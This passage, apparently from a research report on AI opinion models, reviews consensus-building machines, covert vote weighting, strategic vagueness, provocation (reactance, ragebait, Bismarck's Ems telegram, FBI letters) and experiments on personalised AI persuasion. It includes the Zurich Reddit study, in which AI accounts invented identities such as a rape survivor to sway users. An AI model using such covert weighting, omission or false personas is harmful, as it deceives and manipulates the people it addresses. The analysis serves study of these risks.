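These results are more encouraging for opinion models than Pohl and colleagues' finding that models could barely rank arguments for individuals. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more to the high endorsement than any other part of the machine. One likely reason is that the reward model was trained on many people's rankings of similar statements and was given each participant's opinion on the exact question. It also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model without that training. The candidate statements could differ in position as well as wording, which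 probably made people's reactions easier to predict. Some of the gain may have come from choosing statements that almost anyone would find better written.

#### Criticisms

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. The 2024 experiments found that minorities had influence on average, which doesn't guarantee influence to any particular group. Chooi and colleagues propose a rule under which, for example, 30% of participants could block a statement if they all preferred the same 70% of the alternatives to it. In their tests with simulated preferences, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard.

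Other critics question the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, asks what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that people end up in a secondary role. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built the machine to produce convergence and then treated convergence as evidence of success. This is only partly right, because the designers trained the machine to win endorsement and measured changes in people's positions separately.

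High endorsement doesn't prove that a statement represents people well. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from these criticisms that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents them. The machine's round of criticism lets them contest and reshape a statement, but they can't see the predicted rankings that helped select it.

#### If the operator secretly favours one participant

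Suppose Hart is in a group of five. She and one other member prefer statement B, and the other three prefer statement A, so A wins three votes to two. If the operator secretly counts Hart's predicted ranking three times, B wins four to three. If the operator counts it five times, Hart outvotes the other four combined in every comparison. The machine then returns the candidate that the model predicts she will like best, but presents it as the group's statement.

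The participants' own votes offer some protection if the operator counts them honestly. But the rigged selection would already have chosen every statement on their ballot. Five readers might see nothing wrong with four well-written compromises that all avoid Hart's objection.

Unequal weights can also serve a fair purpose by protecting someone whom the group would otherwise ignore. Tessler and colleagues describe the voting rule as a "transparent lever" that could amplify minority views, and an earlier version of the system included an option to consider only the most dissenting participant. If the operator hides the weighting, the other participants don't know they have lost influence, and Hart may take a statement chosen to please her as evidence of what her colleagues think.

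### When the person learns what the wording left out

If Hart supports the closure because she read only that the council would manage traffic, she will find out on the first Saturday what the wording left out. Her opposition may then return, along with a new complaint about the officer. The officer would have gained a few weeks of agreement and made her harder to persuade next time.

Vague wording can also lower opposition, even when nobody intends to deceive. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, warns that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may win high support but deserve a low score for quality. An employer and a union could both sign it and still disagree about what the wage should be. Tessler and colleagues see a similar risk in scaling up the Habermas Machine, because seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce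 short, bland statements.

Vagueness can be useful when all sides know about it. If the employer and the union both know they have left the figure open, they have postponed their disagreement and can cooperate on other matters. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that such ambiguity can hold fragile coalitions together. A language model that settles on one meaning may reveal that the parties meant different things, and so break up the coalition. The officer's email is different because only the officer knows what "manage traffic" leaves out.

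The evidence that concealed disagreements return is mostly indirect. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues the point but reports no experiment on it. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, seeing the combined odds undid the effect of the presentation, but those people had not agreed to anything they could withdraw from. The 2015 moral reframing experiments measured attitudes immediately after people read an article, and never revealed a fact that the article had hidden. A direct test would seek people's agreement to a plan using either a full or an evasive description of it, then tell everyone the details and measure opposition again.

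Even without that evidence, it is possible to work out when concealment would tempt a sender. Let *G* be the sender's gain if the agreement holds, *L* the loss if the target discovers the omission, and *q* the probability of discovery. Compared with having no agreement, concealment pays on average only if

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If discovery would do three times as much harm as the agreement would do good, concealment is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 25%. Hart is almost certain to notice the traffic, so the officer should tell her. But if her vote is final, the officer keeps the closure even after she finds out. Concealment is therefore most tempting when the target can't reverse the decision or will never see its effects.

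The sender also leaves other people's losses out of the calculation. Residents of Bridge Road may be relying on Hart to raise the traffic problem before the vote. If the email keeps her from noticing the problem, they lose their advocate because of an email they haven't read.

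## Wording that provokes a person's opposition

Wording can raise someone's opposition to a plan without changing the plan. It may seem to take away their freedom to choose, threaten their identity or status, link the plan to someone they dislike, or present the dispute as a moral fight between groups. Of these, researchers have tested threats to freedom most thoroughly.

### Threats to freedom

According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that something threatens their freedom want to restore it. They may reject a message or do what it forbids. A driver who was going to move his car anyway may resent a notice ordering him to move it.

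To measure reactance, researchers typically show people a message and ask how angry it made them, how unfavourable their thoughts about it were, and whether they agree with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined results from 33 studies of how messages cause reactance and how reactance affects persuasion. Forceful language caused more reactance than milder language, with a correlation of 0.20. If scores are normally distributed and the groups are of equal size, someone who read the forceful version would report more reactance than someone who read the milder one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

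Forceful language probably changes people's decisions less than it angers them. The correlation between forceful language and anger was 0.21, and between anger and persuasion it was −0.23. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of only about −0.05 for the effect of forceful language on persuasion through anger.

The same analysis found that stressing the benefits of following advice rather than the disadvantages of ignoring it made almost no difference to reactance (a correlation of −0.02). A change of description that alters people's choices, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, may therefore not be a good way to provoke them.

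*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a second meta-analysis, covered 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. It broadly supported the theory, but results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reported that the forceful messages used phrases like "must" and "have to", while the milder ones used "could" and "consider". The number of threatening features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so adding commands won't reliably produce more anger.

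Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes a common questionnaire for measuring this, with items such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". An opinion model might detect this tendency from someone's emails. But a sender who knows that a person is easily provoked still doesn't know which wording will provoke them most.

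*When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, that varied the images in environmental appeals, including the facial expressions of the people shown. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by all the messages, but the choice of image affected both groups similarly. A participant's politics therefore helped predict how threatened they would feel, but not which image would be worse for them.

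### Identity and the backfire effect

One might expect people to defend a belief that matters to their political identity when someone contradicts it. In the strongest version of this idea, the backfire effect, a correction makes people believe a false claim more firmly.

*Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known experiment, by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Participants read a mock news article in which a real quotation from President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Some versions added an official report's finding that Iraq had no such weapons. Conservatives who read this correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

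Later tests have mostly failed to reproduce the result. Nyhan and Reifler found it in 2005, but *Processing political misinformation* notes that when they repeated the test in 2006, the correction made conservatives' belief more accurate. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on many more issues. Poynter (2016) reported their early results, from 8,100 people and 36 issues. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and a simpler phrasing of it did not. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), a later version of their paper, covered more than 10,100 people and 52 issues and found no correction that triggered the effect.

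*Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports that other researchers failed to reproduce a similar result about vaccines. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* discusses two measurement problems that may produce some apparent backfire effects: measuring a belief with a single question, and participants guessing what the researchers expect. Nyhan has since argued, in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, that the more important problem is how to make corrections work better.

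The dispute is now largely about how much corrections help. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín estimated that corrections of scientific misinformation reduced false beliefs by 0.11 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Even the lower end of that interval would be only a very small average backfire. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argue that the estimate is misleading and that corrections work.

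A sender is therefore unlikely to strengthen someone's false belief just by contradicting it. But these experiments mainly measured what people believed, and a person can accept a correction while resenting whoever made it, which may be enough for a sender who wants to provoke them. There is less evidence on threats to status. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* tests patronising language in nutrition advice, on the reasoning that people feel more threatened the more a message seems meant to correct them. It also notes that apparently credible sources have sometimes made people less receptive, though not consistently.

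### Disliked sources and hostile groups

A person may also turn against a plan when they learn who proposed it. *Processing political misinformation* reports experiments on statements by Donald Trump. Participants' beliefs depended more on whether they supported Trump than on the source of the explanation that followed, which had less influence than the researchers expected. By analogy, saying that a disliked politician proposed a plan may provoke more opposition than having a disliked person deliver the news. But the experiments measured belief in factual claims, so they don't show how much opposition to a plan the politician's name would add.

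Naming a proposal's author also gives the reader information. If a landlord has broken several promises, a tenant has good reason to distrust the landlord's next proposal. A sender who falsely attributes a proposal to the landlord is lying, which goes beyond rewording.

Evidence on moral and hostile language comes mostly from social media. *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that political messages spread further when they use moral and emotional words, and that posts expressing hostility towards political opponents get more shares. But people share posts they agree with as well as posts that anger them, so high sharing doesn't show that the language made anyone more opposed to a proposal.

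### Content made to anger

Qi and colleagues studied ragebait, content designed to make people angry so that they pay attention and respond. They analysed Japanese-language posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023. They had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether an author seemed to be trying to provoke readers and whether readers would probably react with anger or disgust. They then trained smaller models to reproduce these judgements. Combined into one detector, these models matched GPT's judgements 84% of the time on a test set. Two human annotators each agreed with GPT on about 75% of a sample of 200 posts, and with each other on 78.5%.

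The detector labelled 6.42% of 17.4 million posts as ragebait. Four topics (party politics, moral condemnation and personal conflict, vaccines and infectious diseases, and gender and discrimination) made up 52% of the content of these posts, compared with 15% for other posts. Ragebait also attracted replies and quote posts faster, but gained likes at about the same rate. In a separate set of posts, the researchers used another model to identify the emotions in people's responses:

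| Emotion in the response | Replies to ragebait | Replies to other posts | Quotes of ragebait | Quotes of other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26.6% | 4.3% | 35.5% | 6.4% |
| Disgust | 57.2% | 19.4% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
| Joy | 48.6% | 81.6% | 43.1% | 82.7% |

(One response could contain several emotions.)

Anger was about six times as common in replies to ragebait as in replies to other posts. Some of this difference follows from how ragebait is defined, because the detector selects posts likely to anger people. Some may come from the topics, since even a mild post about vaccines can attract angry replies. The study was observational and did not compare different wordings of the same point.

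The model also detected no anger in nearly three-quarters of the replies to ragebait. Someone posting to a large audience can accept that rate because a few furious people are enough to start a quarrel, but a sender with one target needs that person to react.

### Wedge issues

Political campaigns provoke groups more selectively. In *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), the political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields studied wedge issues in American presidential elections. A wedge issue divides a party's supporters, so the opposing campaign raises it with those who disagree with their own party. Hillygus and Shields argued that detailed voter data let candidates send such messages to narrow groups.

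The campaign doesn't need to change these voters' opinions on the issue. In Chong and Druckman's formula, the voters already rate their party badly on one consideration, and the message gives that consideration more weight. An opinion model could help someone do the same to one person by finding an issue on which that person already disagrees with an ally. This should be easier than predicting a reaction to new wording, because models predict existing views better. But someone targeting one person needs the model to be right about that person, whereas a campaign can be wrong about many voters and still gain votes.

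### The Ems telegram

In 1870, the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram to provoke France. A relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia had accepted an offer of the Spanish throne, then withdrew after France protested. On 13 July, in the spa town of Ems, the French ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, asked the king to promise never to approve such a candidacy again. The king refused. The official Heinrich Abeken telegraphed an account to Bismarck, who had permission to publish the demand and its rejection.

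Bismarck's *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* contains both Abeken's telegram and Bismarck's edited version. In the telegram, the king has told Benedetti that he is waiting for news from the prince. The news confirms what Benedetti already knows, so the king sends word of this and has nothing further to tell him. Bismarck removed this explanation. In his version, Benedetti makes his demand, and the king "thereupon" refuses to see him again and sends an adjutant to say that there is nothing more to discuss.

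Bismarck's version of the telegram opens with a new statement that Spain had already officially told France of the withdrawal, which makes the French demand look less reasonable. This contradicts his claim, in the memoirs reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, that he shortened the telegram "without adding or altering". But he was probably right that the effect came less from stronger words than from the form, which made an unfinished negotiation look like a final rejection.

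Bismarck predicted that, because of what he called French "touchiness", the text would act like "a red rag upon the Gallic bull". He had asked Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, about the army's readiness, and Moltke preferred an early war to a delayed one. Bismarck wanted France to appear the aggressor. He sent the text to newspapers and embassies, expecting it to be known in Paris before midnight.

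France declared war on 19 July. According to German History in Documents and Images, Germans read the edited text as evidence of a demeaning French ultimatum, while the French thought the king had rudely rejected a sincere diplomatic effort. The other German states joined the war and, in January 1871, the new German Empire.

The telegram may have mattered less than Bismarck suggested. He had reason to exaggerate his part, and France had hinted at war before he edited it. He was also predicting the reaction of a government and its public, which is different from predicting one person's. *On Provocation*, which examines this war, distinguishes personal, performative and popular outrage and argues that they can reinforce one another. If so, a sender may be able to provoke a leader by angering the people whose support the leader needs.

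### The FBI's letters

The FBI aimed its provocations at named individuals. Between 1967 and 1971 it ran a covert programme against black political organisations as part of COINTELPRO, its wider effort to disrupt political groups. The US Senate's Church Committee later investigated, and its report *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party* shows that 233 of the nearly 300 actions the FBI authorised against these organisations targeted the Black Panthers.

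In December 1968, the FBI's Chicago office learned that Jeff Fort, leader of an armed gang called the Blackstone Rangers, had heard that people were insulting him. He didn't know who they were, but had said he would "take care of" them. The office first proposed telling him that local Black Panther leaders were responsible. After talks between the two groups broke down, it proposed sending him an anonymous letter falsely warning that the Panthers planned to have him killed. The office said it hoped Fort would retaliate.

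The office also considered sending a similar warning to the Panthers, but decided against it mainly because it thought they were less likely than the Rangers to react violently. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, approved the letter to Fort in January 1969. The Church Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes between the groups.

A longer campaign exploited tensions between the Panther leaders Huey Newton, then in prison in California, and Eldridge Cleaver, who was living in Algeria. In March 1970, the FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter claiming that Panther leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver assumed that a colleague, Connie Matthews, had written it and expelled three of the party's international representatives. The FBI then forged another letter in Matthews's style and arranged to post it from Paris when she was passing through.

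Some Panthers compared the letters and suspected the FBI or the CIA, but the campaign continued. The FBI tapped the phones of Newton and the party's headquarters, which let it include convincing details in the letters. Newton's brother received a letter warning of a plot to kill Newton and concluded from such details that someone inside the party had written it. By January 1971, the FBI believed that Newton was ready to react violently to any challenge to his leadership, and it ordered its offices to exploit this. In February, Cleaver criticised recent expulsions on television, and Newton expelled him too.

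The FBI declared the campaign a success. Cleaver's wife, Kathleen, testified that the letters and "the whole situation" had helped create uncertainty about whom to believe. The party already had internal disputes and money problems, so nobody can say whether Newton and Cleaver would have split without the FBI.

These cases are better evidence that officials tried to provoke people than that their forecasts were accurate. In San Diego, the FBI sent the Panthers insulting cartoons that appeared to come from US, a rival organisation whose members had killed two Panthers. When the groups began talking about their differences, the FBI sent more cartoons, and its agents later credited the cartoons with a confrontation on 4 April 1969. They had an interest in reporting success. The Church Committee could not establish a direct link between any particular FBI effort and a particular act of violence.

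The letters and cartoons also contained forged identities and false claims, so we can't attribute their effects to framing alone. The FBI had informants, wiretaps and reports of how recipients had reacted to its earlier letters, which is far more than most senders have.

### Getting a reaction and changing a mind

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers had a language model write provocative text for known individuals and then measured their reactions. Using a model of someone's views to provoke them is therefore almost untested. Researchers would probably struggle to get ethical approval to enrage people, but they could test milder irritation and explain the purpose afterwards.

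Provoking a person may be easier than persuading them, because a persuader usually needs the target to accept something, while a provoker needs only a reaction. The target can disbelieve every word of a message and still send a furious reply. A provoker can also try several times, since one outburst may be enough. If each message had an independent 10% chance of causing an outburst, ten messages would have about a 65% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because each message might make the target angrier or more suspicious.

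An opinion model may add little to crude provocation, since most people dislike being insulted. It could help more when the sender mainly wants to influence onlookers. If a committee secretary insults a neighbour in front of the other residents, they will probably side with the neighbour. To make him look unreasonable, the secretary needs wording that enrages him but seems harmless to everyone else, perhaps because it recalls an old quarrel that only he remembers. The secretary must then predict both the neighbour's reaction and the other residents', and current models are unreliable even at predicting one person's response to a message.

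The sender also has to predict what the target will do when angry. The neighbour might shout at a meeting, which would help the secretary, or he might quietly persuade the other drivers to vote against the plan. The FBI had this problem in Los Angeles, where it complained in 1970 that the Panthers feared US members and were taking care to avoid them. Making someone angry is probably easier than changing their mind, but getting them to act in a way that helps the sender may be no easier.

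*On Provocation* describes the pressure that outrage creates as strong but temporary. If the target takes a day to think, a provoker may therefore get no reaction, whereas a persuader may benefit from the delay.

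## How much tailoring to the individual adds to persuasion

A language model can persuade people it has no information about. If an officer uses an opinion model to write to Councillor Hart and she drops her objection, it may be because the model writes persuasively, because it had information about her, or both. The officer has a reason to profile her only if the information helped. Experiments have tested both explanations, but reports of the results often don't distinguish between them.

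### Persuasion without a profile

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved people relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI models moved them.

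| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised their persuasive effect by about a point, but the increase was not statistically significant.

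The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

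In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

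None of the four experiments varied what the AI knew about the participants beforehand, so they can't show whether a profile would have helped.

#### Attitudes and actions

A person can come to agree with a proposal without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reported two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

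The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, even the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results for individual strategies are stronger evidence. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight at winning signatures, with a gain of 16.2 percentage points compared with 23.7 for a combined strategy.

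The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. Most comparisons of personalised and generic messages measure only attitudes, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such comparisons may mislead.

### Isolating the personalisation effect

The personalisation effect is the difference in effect between a message tailored to the individual and an equally good untailored one. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. The same AI writes to both groups with the same aim, but it has accurate information about the people in only one of them. The personalisation effect is *T* − *G*, where *T* is the average effect of the tailored messages and *G* is the average effect of the generic ones.

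Some experiments instead compare tailored messages with messages written for the wrong kind of person. If the average effect of those is *F*, the comparison measures

*T* − *F* = (*T* − *G*) + (*G* − *F*)

Studies that compare well-matched messages with badly matched ones also count the harm done by a bad match, so they can find a large difference even when tailoring adds nothing to a good generic message.

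Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored, mismatched and generic messages. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. The tailored messages used up to nine demographic and political facts about the reader, the mismatched ones used false facts, and the generic ones used none. Averaged across the issues, the tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points, the mismatched ones by 3.12 and the generic ones by 6.20. Tailored messages did 1.71 points better than mismatched ones and 1.37 points worse than generic ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 3.08-point difference between generic and mismatched messages was significant.

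*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Falsely personalised messages consistently raised less than the others, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in one study but not in another.

Experiments on persuasive conversations can also mislead when they lack a comparison group that receives untailored answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant received answers tailored to their stated preferences. Personalisation appeared the most effective strategy in an analysis after the fact, but this advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment that included people who received untailored answers.

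### Conflicting results

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most optimistic findings about tailoring. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. People who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to prefer the advertisement written for that trait. Agreeableness made no clear difference. The researchers repeated the test with 471 people and found the same pattern, even among those who knew that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

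These studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones and measured which advertisement people thought more effective. An introvert may prefer the quieter of two advertisements without being any more likely to buy the phone. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that the wider set of studies by Matz and colleagues also found that people were more willing to pay or donate after personalised messages than after non-personalised ones.

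Hackenburg and Margetts, by contrast, found no overall benefit over generic messages, and giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't reliably help. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages had an effect of 7.29 points and the generic ones 11.94. They suggested that the best case for a policy may depend little on the reader, that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or that it may have reduced readers to off-putting stereotypes. If either of the last two explanations is right, a better model of the reader could still help. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agreed that their result didn't show that personalisation is ineffective in general.

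Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages in two experiments on immigration and schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. Their design could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

#### The 81.2% figure

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported the most widely quoted number on this subject in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. They gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then measured the odds that participants agreed more strongly with their opponent's side after the debate.

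GPT-4 with personal information had odds 81.2% higher than a human without it. This combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of adding the profile. Without a profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human's. Dividing one by the other isolates the profile:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

Personal information therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original article called this difference statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error, changed the value to 0.07, and withdrew the claim that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. The estimate is still large, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from no effect.

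A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cited the 81.2% as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. It described the figure as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data", though that persuader was human.

Participants in the debates also argued for a randomly assigned side, which might not have been their own, whereas Hart would be defending a position she holds.

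#### A small effect in a very large sample

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political chatbots, which also tested selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness. Across three experiments with 76,977 people, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). A typical conversation moved people by about 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

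The researchers tried three methods, and none added more than one point. In the simplest, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the second, they trained chatbots partly on conversations that came with people's opinions, reasons and nine other facts, such as party affiliation and how important they thought the issue was. The third gave the same information to the model that chose which reply to send.

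The third method is close to what a sender does with an opinion model. It scored candidate replies using the person's own views, which the researchers randomly withheld in about half of the conversations. A model that could tell which arguments suited which person should have chosen noticeably better replies when it had those views.

Other changes had larger effects. Telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, while telling it to use moral reframing made it less persuasive.

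#### Tailoring advice to circumstances

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) reported a much larger effect on a different kind of decision. The researchers asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the evidence supported more than one ranking. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and participants ranked the companies again.

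For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, including their work, age, income and household. It used the same company information and followed the same sequence of arguments in every conversation. Without this tailoring, 35.0% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 59.2% with it. Participants also moved closer to the AI's ranking on average. Adapting the AI's tone to people's personalities had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

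People noticed that the AI had tailored its advice. On a seven-point scale, they rated its use of their personal situation at 5.57, compared with 3.39 in the other group, and they felt more influenced by it. The tailoring worked even though people noticed it, which suggests that warnings may not help much. The two groups gave the AI nearly the same ratings for trustworthiness and answer quality.

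But the tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company, which they rated from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices widened by 27.4 points without tailoring and 27.6 with it. So it is unclear whether the tailoring changed what people thought of the companies or only made them more willing to revise a ranking.

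#### Hidden physiological signals

The information used to tailor a message can also change during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about this only after the first two conversations, in one of which the chatbot had received the measurements.

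Before the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. After the disclosure, the difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, though participants may also have been tired or bored by then. Across all the conversations with a clear direction of change, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

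The measurements may not have caused the difference. When sensing was on, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which the researchers removed when sensing was off. With sensing on, it also asked fewer questions and had shorter conversations, which might make it more persuasive to anyone. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw signs of emotional adaptation when the chatbot had the instructions without the data, but that test didn't measure persuasion. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether the target's own signals matter.

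### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried personalised persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers did not. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

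According to the researchers' draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the AI replied in one of three ways. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the post's author, which another language model had inferred from their posting history. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds in the forum. The researchers measured whether the post's author awarded a "delta", the forum's public mark for a reply that changed their view.

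The draft reported deltas for about 18% of personalised replies, 17% of generic replies and 9% of replies from the specially trained model, compared with about 3% for human users. This gap led to headlines that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people.

Those headlines relied on a non-randomised comparison. Human users choose which posts to answer, and many write quick remarks without trying hard to persuade. Some of the AI accounts also invented identities and experiences, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who awarded a delta may have been responding to a false claim of first-hand experience that an honest commenter couldn't have made.

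After protests from the moderators and Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish a full paper, so other researchers can't examine the data properly. The comparison between personalised and generic replies was randomised, but the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore a weak null result on whether profiling helps, although people often cite it as showing that personalised AI is powerful.

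### Why the results differ

The experiments gave the AI different information, compared it with different alternatives and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Information about the person | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first studies | One personality trait | Message for the opposite trait | Which advertisement seems more effective | Match preferred for three of four traits |
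| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Generic message | Agreement | −1.37 points, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Same AI without them | Odds of greater agreement | +49%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political chatbots | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | Same AI without them | Agreement | +0.43 points |
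| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | Same AI with the person's ranking and reasons | Changing a ranking | 35.0% to 59.2% |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | Heart rate and pupil size | Same AI without them or the instructions to adapt | Rated persuasiveness | +1.42 on a 7-point scale |

The pattern may depend on whether the information bears on the decision. The quantity of information doesn't explain it, since people's own opinions and reasons produced only a small gain. Someone's age and income affect how much risk they can sensibly take with an investment, so advice that mentions them may be more useful as well as more persuasive. Age and income have less to do with whether sanctions against China are a good idea. If this is right, tailoring will help most when a proposal affects people differently and the message can explain how it affects the person reading it.

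The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. In a conversation, an AI without a profile already does some tailoring, because it reads the person's replies and can answer their objections. Rahman and colleagues also gave every version of the AI the participant's initial ranking and reasons, so their result is the gain from adding the participant's circumstances and values.

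Some outcomes are easier to change than others. People ranking three similar companies have little reason to defend their first choice, whereas many people have held their political opinions for years. Tailoring can also change one measure of a decision without changing another, as happened with the investment ratings.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation helps most, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help. A personalised approach has more options than a generic one, so an ideal persuader would never do worse with a profile, since it could ignore one that didn't help. An actual language model may use an unhelpful profile anyway, as GPT-4 seems to have done on China sanctions, and write a weaker message than it would have without one.

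### From average effects to one opponent

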